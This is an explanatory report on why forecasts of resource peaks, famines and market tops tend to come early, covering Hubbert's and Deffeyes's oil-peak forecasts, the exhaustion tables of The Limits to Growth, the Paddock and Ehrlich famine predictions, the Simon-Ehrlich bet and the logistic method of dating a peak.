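# Forecasting when resource peaks and market bubbles will end, and why the forecasts are usually early

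## What counts as predicting a top, and as being early

Forecasters have tried to predict when decades of growth in oil output, coal use, population and share prices will end. The best known of them is M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) reports that he predicted in 1956 that oil output in the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970, and that it peaked in 1970 and then fell for 38 years. Hubbert's followers applied the same reasoning to the whole world, and "peak oil" became the name for the idea that world production would soon peak and then decline for good. In financial markets, the corresponding event is the end of a bubble, which is a rise in prices that the earnings of the underlying assets cannot support.

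People who forecast resource peaks or the end of market bubbles have a reputation for being early, meaning they correctly predict that growth will slow or end but expect it too soon. Testing that reputation requires establishing what each forecaster predicted and what would count as the predicted event.

### Whether and when

Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had been Hubbert's colleague at Shell's research laboratory in Houston and later taught at Princeton, made one of the most precise forecasts on record. In the opening lines of his book *Beyond Oil* (2005), available online as Macmillan's *Why Look Beyond Oil?*, he wrote that world crude oil production must someday peak and start to decline, that the peak would come in late 2005 or the first few months of 2006, and that it would fall on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005.

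The claim that oil output must peak someday needs almost no evidence, because oil in the ground is finite and yearly extraction cannot rise for ever. No production figure could refute the claim, since it is compatible with a peak in 2005 or in 2205. Production figures can eventually confirm or refute Deffeyes's window of late 2005 to early 2006, but the finiteness of oil alone does not support that window. He also needed an estimate of how much oil there was and a theory of how output changes as the stock runs down. To name a single day, he needed both to be far more accurate.

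Forecasters who say only that growth must end are hard to prove wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained in a class published by Edge (2015) that prominent pundits say dramatic things without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Deffeyes deserves some credit for giving a date that could be proved wrong.

Comparing forecasts of this kind takes four terms:

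- A top is the moment at which a quantity reaches its highest value before a lasting decline. If yearly oil output runs 80, 84, 83, 79 and 75 million barrels a day (mb/d) and goes on falling, the top is in the second year.
- The timing error is the actual date of the top minus the forecast date, so it is positive when the forecast was early. A forecast of 2005 for a top that came in 2012 has a timing error of +7 years.
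- An open forecast is one whose top has not yet occurred, so that its timing error has a known minimum and no known value. If the forecast was 2005 and output is still climbing in 2025, the error is at least +20 years.
- The hazard rate is the chance that the top comes in the next period, given that it has not come yet. If 50 booms reach their fifth year and 5 of them top out during it, the hazard rate for that year is 10%.

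A forecaster can be almost sure that growth will end and still have no good date to offer. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year and never changes. The chance that growth survives another *n* years is then 0.9 to the power *n*. The top has a 41% chance of coming within 5 years and a 99.5% chance of coming within 50, yet no single year has more than a 10% chance, and the most likely year is always the next one. A forecaster who confidently names a date is claiming that the hazard rate will stay low until then and rise steeply at that point, and needs to know what sets the date to support that claim.

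### How Deffeyes arrived at a day

Deffeyes assumed that oil output over time follows a symmetrical bell curve (the yearly increments of a logistic curve), so that the top comes when half of the ultimate stock has been extracted. The ultimate stock is all the oil that people will ever extract, including past output. Deffeyes (2006), in *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding*, put it at 2.013 trillion barrels, which makes the halfway mark 1.0065 trillion. Cumulative output was 0.9812 trillion barrels at the end of 2004 and 1.00748 trillion at the end of 2005. On that estimate, the world reached the halfway mark after producing 25.3 billion of 2005's 26.3 billion barrels, about 96% of the way through the year. Deffeyes gave the day as 16 December 2005 and wrote that the prediction he had posted in January 2004, Thanksgiving, was three weeks off.

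The three-week difference between the dates comes from applying the same method with an extra year of figures, so it is not a timing error in the sense defined above. Neither date was based on an observed fall in output, and in the same note Deffeyes recorded that world production had risen by 0.8% in 2005.

According to *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, each billion barrels added to a world stock of 2 trillion delays the peak by about 5.5 days. To predict the peak to within one day, a forecaster must therefore know the ultimate stock to within about 180 million barrels, which is less than one part in ten thousand and roughly what the world pumped in two and a half days. An error of 1% in the stock moves the predicted date by almost four months, and an error of 10% moves it by three years. The choice of equation can matter even more. *World's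 oil production peak reckoned in near future* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2002) modified the equation behind a recent forecast of 2035 and got a peak around 2005.

Deffeyes knew that the day was partly a joke. The blog post *thanksgiving day peak* (2005) quotes him calling it "a bit silly" and tying it to the top of a mathematically smooth curve. In *Beyond Oil* he explained that he was predicting the peak of a smoothed average of annual production, around which individual years vary like wine vintages. That is a sensible thing to predict but much harder to test, which became a problem almost at once. In the middle of 2004, Deffeyes noted that output had grown only 3% between 1998 and 2003 and concluded that world production had ceased to grow. Output then rose 3.5% in 2004, more than in the previous five years combined. In a January 2005 note, reproduced in the blog post *Deffeyes' current events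 on Hubbert's Peak* (2005), he read the rise as part of the normal jitter. He may have been right, but unless a forecaster says how many years go into the average, no production figure can count against the forecast.

### Why confirmation comes late

A record high counts as a top only if a decline follows. When Caltech announced a lecture by Deffeyes for 1 December 2005, it cautioned that nobody could tell precisely when oil had peaked until the world was in a definite decline. In the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Peak oil pundit visits Alaska* (2006), energy specialist Rich Seifert said that even the American oil peak was not really clear until a year or two later.

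The shape of the curve adds to the delay. World Oil's *Supply and Demand* describes a bell curve that Deffeyes fitted to conventional oil output in the 48 contiguous American states. The curve stays within 2% of its maximum for about ten years, so annual fluctuations of about 3%, a size Deffeyes was willing to disregard in 2004, could put the year of highest output almost anywhere in that decade. The fitted curve peaks in 1976, six years after actual output did, even though the fit was made with decades of decline already on record.

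In February 2006, Deffeyes announced that he could refer to the world oil peak in the past tense and that he was now a historian. Nearly four years later, Resilience's *Thanks for the blessings of oil* (2009) said that he might have been right, and that production figures were too uncertain to show anything except the biggest trends.

The oil market of 2026 shows how misleading a recent decline can be. *Record High February World Oil Production* (Ovi, 2026), which compiles figures from the US Energy Information Administration, puts world output of crude oil and condensate (light liquids that come up with natural gas) at a record 86.7 mb/d that February. The war with Iran then cut supply. The agency's June projection showed output falling to 73.7 mb/d in May, a 15% drop in three months and far steeper than anything in Deffeyes's forecast, then reaching a new high of 87.8 mb/d in December 2027.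 *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that by October total supply had recovered to within 2.9 mb/d of its level a year earlier. February 2026 may still be the top, but most of the fall after it had nothing to do with the amount of oil in the ground.

### Which oil, and which maximum

In *Comments on the book*, a review of Deffeyes's first book on the subject, Laherrere (2002) complained that the book never defined "oil". Whether the Thanksgiving 2005 forecast was right depends on that definition.

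*Has the World Already Passed “Peak Oil”?* (Inman, 2010) reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, concluded in 2010 that output of conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. Conventional crude is the oil that flows from ordinary wells. On that measure, Deffeyes missed by between one and thirteen months, and his wider window may have been exactly right. But even on this favourable measure, the IEA's *Recent policy moves a start but much stronger action is needed* projected a plateau of just under 69 mb/d, rather than the decline that Deffeyes expected. It also projected growth in natural gas liquids (ethane, propane and similar products separated from gas) and in unconventional sources such as the Canadian oil sands.

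With oil sands, shale oil and condensate included, output was 83.6 mb/d in 2018, fell below that level in each of the next six years, and then reached a new record of 85.8 mb/d in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. At the end of 2024, an observer could have dated the top to 2018 and cited six years of lower output as evidence. The same observer would have found no top if they had also counted natural gas liquids, because that total had already passed its 2019 high of 95.1 mb/d in 2023. It reached 100.6 mb/d in 2025.

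Deffeyes wrote of "annual world crude oil production", which fits the series that includes condensate better than the one that excludes it. He also forecast that production would fall to 90% of its peak by 2019. Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* that extraction in 2018 was nearly 14% above the 2005 level. Smil calls this crude oil, but his tonnage matches the Energy Institute's total, which includes natural gas liquids, so critics of peak oil can also switch between measures. Deffeyes was wrong about the decline by a wide margin on either of the broader measures.

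For a high to count as a top, the decline after it must last, but it need not be permanent. American output stayed below its 1970 high until 2018. Ohio's wells peaked in the 1890s, and the state did not pass that level until 2019. Both early highs were tops, because the declines lasted for decades, but neither was the final maximum. Deming points out that Hubbert allowed for "one or several maxima" in the life of a fuel. Someone who forecast a top for the United States around 1970 was right, unless they also forecast that output would never again be so high. Deffeyes was forecasting the final maximum.

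Share prices raise the same problem. If railway shares fall by half and stay down while the overall market keeps rising, a forecast of a top in railway shares has come true, but a forecast of a top in the market is still undecided.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

By December 2026, 21 years had passed since the date Deffeyes predicted, but his minimum timing error is a little over 20 years, because the highest output so far came in February 2026. The error will be larger if output sets another record. In general, the minimum error is the time from the predicted date to the date of the highest value so far, because the final maximum cannot have come before that.

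Leaving out such cases until the answer is in biases the result, because the forecasts that stay open longest past their dates are the most wrong. Suppose five forecasters each predict a different top. Three of the tops have come, with timing errors of −1, 0 and +2 years. The other two forecasts are still open, with errors of at least +10 and +20 years. The closed cases alone average +4 months, which looks like excellent forecasting, but all five together average at least +6.2 years. The median is a better summary here because it stays at +2 years however long the two open cases run.

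The count should also include forecasts whose dates haven't arrived yet. A forecast that world oil production will peak in 2040 has, so far, a timing error of at least −14 years. If the peak comes in 2030, the forecast will have been ten years late, but nobody can mark it wrong before then. While a quantity is still growing, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong, so a count taken during the growth will record no forecasts as late.

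### What different kinds of evidence can show

A single case such as Deffeyes's forecast shows how an error arises but not how common it is, and the conclusion can depend on which case is chosen. In 1956 Hubbert supported his single-peaked curve with the history of oil production in Ohio, which until then had one main peak and a slow decline. The same paper included Illinois, where production reached a second peak about four times as high as the first after prospectors began using the seismograph in 1937.

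A collection of forecasts can show how often predicted dates are wrong, and whether they are too early or too late, provided that someone selected the forecasts by a rule that did not depend on how they turned out. In a review of studies of long-range forecasts, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving found that vague wording can make a forecast difficult or impossible to judge afterwards. Collections therefore tend to include forecasters who gave a date, and they may differ from those who did not.

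In a simulation, a researcher generates artificial histories with a known top, hides everything after some earlier point, and checks how closely a method recovers the date. This separates the method's limits from the luck of any one case, but the results apply only to a world that behaves like the simulated one. Market studies select episodes by a rule, such as every industry whose shares doubled within two years, and count how many later crashed. Because the rule also captures booms that never crashed, researchers can use these studies to estimate a hazard rate, which they can't do from a list of famous bubbles. The results depend on the thresholds the researcher chooses, and many of the episodes overlap in time, so a hundred of them may carry much less information than a hundred independent ones.

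## Fixed limits and exponential growth: the famine and depletion forecasts of 1967 to 1980

The simplest way to date a peak is to assume a fixed limit and a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year, then calculate when the quantity will reach the limit. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued similarly in 1798 that unchecked population grows exponentially while food supply grows only in constant increments. Charles Hall and John Day, two ecologists who defend the idea of limits in American Scientist (2009), concede that his premise has not held since 1800, because population has grown about sevenfold while nutrition has improved. In the late 1960s and 1970s, several American authors revived the argument and extended it to metals and oil, and some attached dates to it.

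### How long a fixed stock lasts

A mineral's reserves are the part of it that is known and worth extracting at present prices with present technology. Dividing reserves by present annual use gives the number of years they would last if use stayed constant. Call that number S. If use grows at a rate g, the reserves run out sooner. Taking present annual use as one unit, use after t years is e^(gt), and total use over T years is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The reserves run out when that total equals S, so the exhaustion time is

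T = ln(1 + gS) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) applied this formula to 19 minerals and fuels. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, officials and industrialists. The team put known oil reserves at 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at the rate of use at the time, and expected use to grow by 3.9% a year. With S = 31 and g = 0.039, gS is 1.21, the natural logarithm of 2.21 is 0.79, and T is 0.79/0.039, or about 20 years. To allow for discoveries, the team repeated the calculation with five times the reserves and got 50 years.

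| Resource | Years at constant use | Growth of use per year | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 (1979) | 29 (1999) |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 (1985) | 61 (2031) |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9% | 20 (1990) | 50 (2020) |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 (1991) | 48 (2018) |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4% | 31 (2001) | 55 (2025) |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 (2065) | 154 (2124) |

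The numbers of years come from the book, and the calendar dates count from 1970. For gold, oil, copper and aluminium, even the date calculated with five times the reserves has passed, and the world still extracts all four. In practice, output peaks before a resource runs out, rather than growing at a constant rate until then, because the remaining deposits become harder to extract. A peak date calculated from the same figures would therefore have been even earlier.

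Five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long, because consumption keeps growing. At 3.9% annual growth, the world would use seven times as much oil in 2020 as in 1970. Meadows and colleagues concluded that "precise numerical assumptions about the limits of the earth are unimportant" beside exponential growth. That is reasonable for judging whether growth can continue for centuries, but it is bad advice for forecasting a date, since the two estimates of the oil stock put exhaustion in 1990 and in 2020.

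The formula also assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate, and this assumption affects the date more when the stock is larger. Known oil reserves would last 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year and 31 years if it did not grow. Five times those reserves would last 50 years with the same growth and 155 years without it. The reserve figures imply that the world was using about 40 mb/d. Growth of 3.9% a year would have raised that to about 340 mb/d by 2025, but output that year, including natural gas liquids, was 100.6 mb/d, which implies growth of about 1.7% a year. At that rate, five times the reserves would last 76 years instead of 50.

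Meadows and colleagues calculated that if demand for chromium kept growing exponentially, it would exceed supply in 235 years, even if people recycled all chromium from 1970 onwards. By then annual demand would be more than 400 times the 1970 level and would exceed the entire reserve. It is hard to believe that demand would keep growing for that long, let alone that a lack of supply would stop it.

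Both inputs made T too short, so the forecast dates were too early. The stock figures were too low because reserves exclude whatever nobody has yet found or made profitable to extract. The world has since used about three times the oil that counted as reserves in 1970, because companies kept adding to them. The growth rates were too high because they came from the post-war boom, when the use of most materials was rising unusually fast.

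### Famine by 1975

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. The limit in their forecast was the grain that the United States could spare. A socialist review of October 1968 (*Book Review*) summarised their forecast that from 1975 America would be unable to feed the "hungry nations" as well as its domestic and commercial customers, and that Canada, Australia and Argentina would not make up the difference. The Paddocks therefore proposed triage, the battlefield practice of giving scarce medical supplies to the wounded who can benefit most. They would have abandoned India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless. According to The PorPor Books Blog, they classed Libya and the Gambia as able to survive without immediate aid, and would have sent food to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia.

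Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife Anne, in May 1968. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* describes him as an entomologist then little known outside his field. The book opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. Later editions changed this to the 1970s and 1980s. The book sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*.

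Partway through the decade the forecast looked plausible. Time reported famine in Ethiopia, across the Sahel and in parts of Tanzania and Kenya, and warned that one poor harvest could bring mass hunger to India. Another Time report, *What to Do*, found that death rates were rising again in ten sub-Saharan countries, parts of Central America and some rural areas of India, after twenty years of decline. The Paddocks published a new edition of their book with a new introduction and postscript, and dropped the year from the title, which became *Time of famines* (Paddock and Paddock, 1976).

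The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people, many of them in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. War and government policy had much to do with the deaths in Cambodia, and none of these famines became global. According to an online encyclopedia entry on Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, the world death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, and calories per person have risen by 24%. India, which the Paddocks had judged beyond help, became largely self-sufficient in grain. Egypt's population has more than tripled, and the country feeds it partly by importing more wheat than the Paddocks thought anyone could supply.

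If two estimates are roughly right, hunger killed fewer people each year after Ehrlich's forecast than before it, even though the population was growing fast. Meadows and colleagues estimated that malnutrition was already causing, directly or indirectly, perhaps 10 to 20 million deaths a year around 1970. The United Nations keeps no official count of hunger deaths, but according to the encyclopedia entry, Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968, or 5 to 7 million a year. His defenders can point out that people also die of hunger outside famines, and that by this count he was right about the number but a few decades early. But at the rate Meadows and colleagues estimated, hunger would have killed 100 to 200 million people in a decade without getting any worse.

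Even if the forecast had come true, world population would not necessarily have peaked. It was growing by more than 70 million a year, so 300 million extra deaths spread over a decade would have slowed growth without stopping it. Population is still rising in 2026, so every forecast of its peak remains unresolved.

### Harvests and births

The Paddocks knew that Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, was developing high-yielding wheat. According to The PorPor Books Blog, they judged it too little to save India, Egypt, Haiti or the Philippines. They underestimated how much the new crops would increase harvests, and how quickly. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, five years before the famine they had predicted.

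Meadows and colleagues had thought harder about yields, and their mistake is more instructive. They calculated that there would be a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if each person went on needing 0.4 hectares of farmland. Each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years, roughly the time population then took to double. They also had evidence that each doubling would cost more than the last. Raising world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966 had taken increases of 63% in annual spending on tractors, 146% in annual investment in nitrate fertiliser and 300% in annual pesticide use.

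The mistake is to treat higher yields as a one-time gain. If demand grows at rate g, the limit rises at rate h, and the limit starts at L times present demand, demand reaches the limit after ln(L)/(g − h) years. Suppose half the available land is in use, so L is 2, and demand grows at 2.1% a year. With fixed yields, the shortage comes in 33 years. If yields rise by 1.6% a year, it comes in about 140 years, and if they rise as fast as demand, it never comes. World cereal yields have risen by about 1.6% a year since 1970, from 1.8 tonnes a hectare to more than 4, and farmers now feed the world with about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Neither yields nor population can rise for ever, but a forecaster who allows for only one or two doublings in yield is assuming that yields will then stop rising, and that assumption determines the predicted date of the shortage.

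Meanwhile g was falling. World population growth peaked at a little above 2% a year in the 1960s, and by the late 1990s it was below the growth rate of yields. *The Limits to Growth* projected 7 billion people by 2000, but the world didn't reach that number until 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported that births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008, figures that fit the developing countries better than the world as a whole. Ehrlich and the MIT team wrote at almost exactly the time population growth was fastest, which is when any method that extrapolates the latest growth rate does worst.

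Hall and Day make the serious counterargument that harvests kept pace because farmers used more and more cheap fossil fuel to run machinery and make fertiliser. In their view, farmers escaped one limit by using up another stock. Modern farming does depend heavily on fossil energy, but this makes the date of a food crisis depend on the date of an energy crisis, which is no easier to predict.

### Simon's argument and the bet of 1980

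Julian Simon, an American economist, thought the whole method was wrong. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Users then waste less of it and switch to other materials, mining companies dig poorer ores and search for new deposits, and inventors have a reason to find something better. Simon added that people want copper for its uses, such as carrying electricity and telephone calls. Telephone companies later replaced much of their copper cable with glass fibre. On this view, the 36 years of copper in the 1972 table reflect how far ahead mining companies had looked for deposits, and are little help in predicting when copper will run out.

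His side could cite a 1963 study by the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, which found that the inflation-adjusted prices of basic resources other than forest products had not risen in nine decades. But Hall and Day report that the environmental scientist Cutler Cleveland reanalysed the study in 1991 and found that extracting each tonne took more and more energy as the best ores ran down, and that prices stayed flat only because energy was getting cheaper. If he is right, the old price record is a poor guide to what would happen when energy gets expensive, though his finding can't be used to predict when that will be.

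*The Limits to Growth* also contains a version of Simon's mechanism. Its chromium model includes rising extraction costs, better mining technology and a shift to other metals. In the model, chromium use rose and then fell in a bell shape, and the reserves lasted 125 years, 30 years longer than the simple formula gives. Doubling the reserves added only another 20 years. The book presents this as depletion, but Simon could have described it as a success in which people gradually stop needing chromium.

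In 1980 Simon offered to bet anyone that the price of a raw material would not rise after inflation. The challenger could choose the material and any end date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, the physicists John Holdren and John Harte. They picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576 because the basket had lost about 58% of its real value.

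Simon was right about the direction of prices, but ten years is a short time in metal markets. Hall and Day attribute the result to the recession of the early 1980s, which cut demand for all raw materials. The price of tin also fell because the international cartel that had been holding it up collapsed in 1985. Hall and Day add that Ehrlich would have made "a small fortune" if he had placed the bet a decade before they wrote, because demand from China and declining ore grades had raised most raw material prices two to ten times.

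In 2010, Katherine Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy did a similar exercise in 2020 and found that Simon would have won most. The results differ mainly because the two teams measured price differently. Kiel's team adjusted for consumer prices, while Pooley and Tupy calculated how long a worker had to work to buy the metals. Wages have risen faster than consumer prices over the century, so a metal can become more expensive relative to other goods and still take less work to buy. Simon cared most about how much work it took to buy resources, so Pooley and Tupy's measure suits his theory better, although the bet didn't use it.

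Neither count helps much in predicting when a metal will run out, because prices can double in a boom without any shortage in the ground and can fall for a decade while miners use up the best deposits. A forecast that copper output would peak in 1991 would have been wrong even if Ehrlich had won the bet.

### What *The Limits to Growth* did and did not forecast

Critics often say that the Club of Rome predicted the end of oil by 2000. A commentary on the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici's website, also titled *The limits to growth*, says the book contains no such prediction, only a table showing that known reserves equalled about 30 years of consumption. This is mostly right, since Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors than either index in the table could express. However, the table also gives a shorter figure of 20 years, from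 an index they described as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued. Readers who took this figure for a forecast overlooked the condition, but the phrase "probable lifetime" made that mistake easier.

The book based its main argument on a different calculation, made with the team's computer model of the world, in which population, industrial capital, food, resources and pollution all affect one another. The model's "standard run" assumed no great change in values or in how the economy works, and it began with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, eight times the figure for oil in the table. In this run, industry grows until resources are so depleted that obtaining more takes most of its capital. Investment then falls behind wear and tear, and industry shrinks, as does farming, which depends on industrial products. Population keeps growing for a time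 and then falls as deaths rise. All of this happens in the twenty-first century.

The team then tried to prevent the collapse:

- Doubling the resources led to a collapse from pollution instead.
- Adding recycling, so that industry needed only a quarter as much new material per unit of output, again ended in pollution.
- Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter as well let growth continue until food ran short.
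- Adding both a doubling of crop yields and perfect voluntary birth control still brought growth to an end before 2100, this time through eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together.

These results are less independent than they look, because the team introduced most of the improvements as one-off changes in 1975, and industrial growth then resumed and offset them. The logarithm in the exhaustion formula similarly limits the effect of a larger supply. If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at current use lasts 60, and one twice as large lasts 76. If the model let recycling or pollution control keep improving by a few per cent every year, the crises could come much later, or growth could slow for other reasons first.

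Meadows and colleagues did not claim to know the date. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, kept the time scale vague on purpose, wrote that the exact timing was "not meaningful", and said that none of the runs was a prediction. In this report's terms, the runs are scenarios, which show what follows from stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. Meadows and colleagues did draw one firm conclusion from the runs, that without major change in the present system, population and industrial growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That sets a deadline of 2072. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a summary on the organisation's website, states more loosely that the earth probably cannot support present rates of growth much beyond 2100. Neither statement has failed yet, and both would be hard to refute, because if growth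 continues past the deadline, a defender can say that the system changed.

Several researchers have since compared the runs with what happened. Hall and Day judged the values for 2008 "very close" to the data, but warned that figures over so long a period are hard to obtain. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run better than the book's more optimistic ones. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that two other runs fitted the data most closely. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues re-estimated the model's parameters and again got growth followed by collapse, with most turning points a few years later than in the original.

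This fit is respectable for a model from 1972, and better than the model's reputation. It supports the model's account of growth, but it is weak evidence for a collapse, because the runs that collapse and the runs that do not look much alike while everything is still growing. Herrington's two best-fitting runs diverge only around 2020. The original authors themselves said that their model was valid, if at all, only up to the point where growth ends.

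Hall and Day's own article shows the risk of reading too much into a recent fit. They wrote in 2009 that world oil production appeared to have peaked and was declining. Hall had planned for this since 1970, when he estimated that the effects of peak oil would arrive around his retirement in 2008. But world output of crude oil and condensate has since set new records.

### Whether the warnings helped

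Ehrlich also argued in his defence that warnings like his had helped to prevent the disaster. This is possible in principle. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall and the city repairs it, the bridge stays up and the engineer looks wrong. But the bridge would also stay up if it had never been in danger. The order of events can partly settle whether a warning helped, because a warning cannot have caused something that began before it.

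The high-yielding crops that proved *Famine 1975!* and *The Population Bomb* wrong came before either book, so the books did not prompt their development. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, a year before the first book and two years before the second. That same year, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released its best-known high-yielding rice. India harvested a record wheat crop in the spring of 1968, just as *The Population Bomb* was coming out. Worry about hunger did motivate the plant breeders and the foundations that paid them, but that worry was older and more general than the books.

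Ehrlich has a better case on births, though not a strong one. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and fertility in South Korea and Taiwan was already falling in the 1960s. Governments and aid agencies spent much more on family planning after 1968, and a book with two million readers probably helped build support for that spending. Ehrlich himself told The Christian Science Monitor that birth rates had fallen because of government-sponsored education, especially of women, jobs for women, information about contraception and the cost of raising a large family. Public alarm may have encouraged some of these policies, but it also contributed to abuses in India, where the government sterilised millions of people in 1975–77, many of them under pressure or by force.

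Even a large effect on births could not have prevented the famine Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s, only a much later one. Children whose births were prevented after 1968 would have been six at most in 1975, and would have eaten very little of that year's harvest. Meadows and colleagues explained that a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement level, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

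Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve in spite of any crash programme, so if a programme did save them, the forecast was still wrong. Someone could argue that the book was useful as a warning because it pushed people to act, but that would not make its prediction correct. *The Limits to Growth* avoided this problem by saying from the start that people could alter the trends. But it can't be credited with averting a collapse so far, because no government has adopted as a whole its programme of deliberate limits on the growth of population and industrial capital, and the collapse in its standard run was not due until the present century.

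## Fitting a curve to past output: Hubbert's method and the American oil peak of 1970

Sixteen years before *The Limits to Growth* used its exhaustion formula to estimate when resources would run out, Hubbert had found a way to estimate when their output would peak. He started from the fact that the area under a graph of an oil region's yearly output, over the region's whole life, must equal the ultimate stock, U. Anyone who knows U and the output so far can estimate when output will peak.

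Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, fitted the curve by hand on squared paper. Each rectangle on his graph for the United States was one billion barrels a year high and 25 years wide, so it represented 25 billion barrels. An ultimate stock of 150 billion barrels filled six rectangles, and companies had already extracted a little more than two rectangles' worth. Output was still rising, so the peak was still ahead, but the remaining four rectangles also had to hold a long decline, because oil comes out of old fields slowly. Hubbert found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that met these conditions without peaking in about 1965.

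### The logistic equation

Hubbert later replaced the hand-drawn curve with the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had devised in 1838 to describe population growth. If Q is cumulative output and P is output per year, then

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

At the start, Q is tiny compared with U, so the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at about the rate k. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* interprets the two parts economically. Q roughly measures the size of the oil business, including its wells, pipelines and customers, and a bigger business produces more. The bracket is the share of the oil still in the ground, and extraction gets harder as that share shrinks. Output peaks at kU/4 a year, when Q = U/2, and then falls as steeply as it rose.

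The equation also gives a date. The ratio of oil left to oil used, (U − Q)/Q, shrinks at the constant rate k, and the top comes when that ratio reaches 1. If cumulative output is Q0 at date t0, the top comes at

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(U/Q0 − 1)

Dividing the first equation by Q turns it into a straight line:

P/Q = k − (k/U)Q

A forecaster plots each year's output as a share of cumulative output (P/Q) against cumulative output (Q) and draws a line through the points. The line meets the vertical axis at k and the horizontal axis at U, which is an estimate of the stock based on production figures alone. American output in 1955 was 4.6% of the 52.4 billion barrels extracted by the end of that year, and output in 1971 was 3.3% of a cumulative 96 billion. A line through those two points gives a k of 6.2% and a U of about 207 billion barrels, and cumulative output reached half of that in early 1974.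 Deffeyes used Oil & Gas Journal figures for every year from 1958 onwards and got a k of 5.5%, a U of 220 billion barrels and a peak in 1975. He ignored the earliest years, whose points scatter widely because P and Q were both small.

### How much the stock matters

Hubbert did not use the logistic equation in 1956, but it reproduces his dates. Cumulative output was 52.4 billion barrels at the start of that year. If U is 150 billion barrels, the ratio of oil left to oil used is 1.86, and its natural logarithm is 0.62. Dividing that by a k of 7%, close to the 6.9% he later fitted to the American data, puts the peak about nine years ahead.

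| Ultimate stock (billion barrels) | Top if k is 7% | Top if k matches output in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1965 | 1965 |
| 200 | 1971 | 1973 |
| 300 | 1978 | 1984 |
| 400 | 1983 | 1992 |
| 590 | 1989 | 2002 |

A forecaster who estimated the total at 150 billion barrels when it was really 200 billion would have underestimated the oil by a quarter but predicted the peak only six years early. The error in the date is small because, as in the exhaustion formula, the stock enters the formula through a logarithm. Once U is much larger than Q0, each doubling of the stock delays the peak by about ln(2)/k, which is ten years when k is 7%.

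However, the middle column makes the method look more accurate than it is. It holds k at 7% for every stock, which for 400 billion barrels implies output of 3.2 billion barrels in 1955, a third more than companies produced. The last column sets k so that the curve passes through actual output. A larger stock then requires a lower growth rate, and the peak for 400 billion barrels moves to 1992. A moderate error in the stock still gives a nearly correct date, but an error of a factor of two makes the date wrong by about twenty years.

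Slow growth makes the problem worse. If k were 2%, each doubling of the stock would delay the top by 35 years.

### Where Hubbert got his numbers

Hubbert built his estimate of 150 billion barrels from other geologists' work. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because companies had become better at extracting oil from known fields, and added 20 billion for the seabed off Texas, Louisiana and California. As a check, he subtracted the natural gas liquids from an estimate by another oil geologist, Wallace Pratt, and got 144 billion.

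He then asked what would happen if 150 billion barrels was too low by 50 billion, as much oil as eight fields the size of East Texas, and found that the peak moved only to about 1970. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* calls the extra 50 billion arbitrary, though it raised his estimate to 200 billion, the upper end of what most industry experts then believed.

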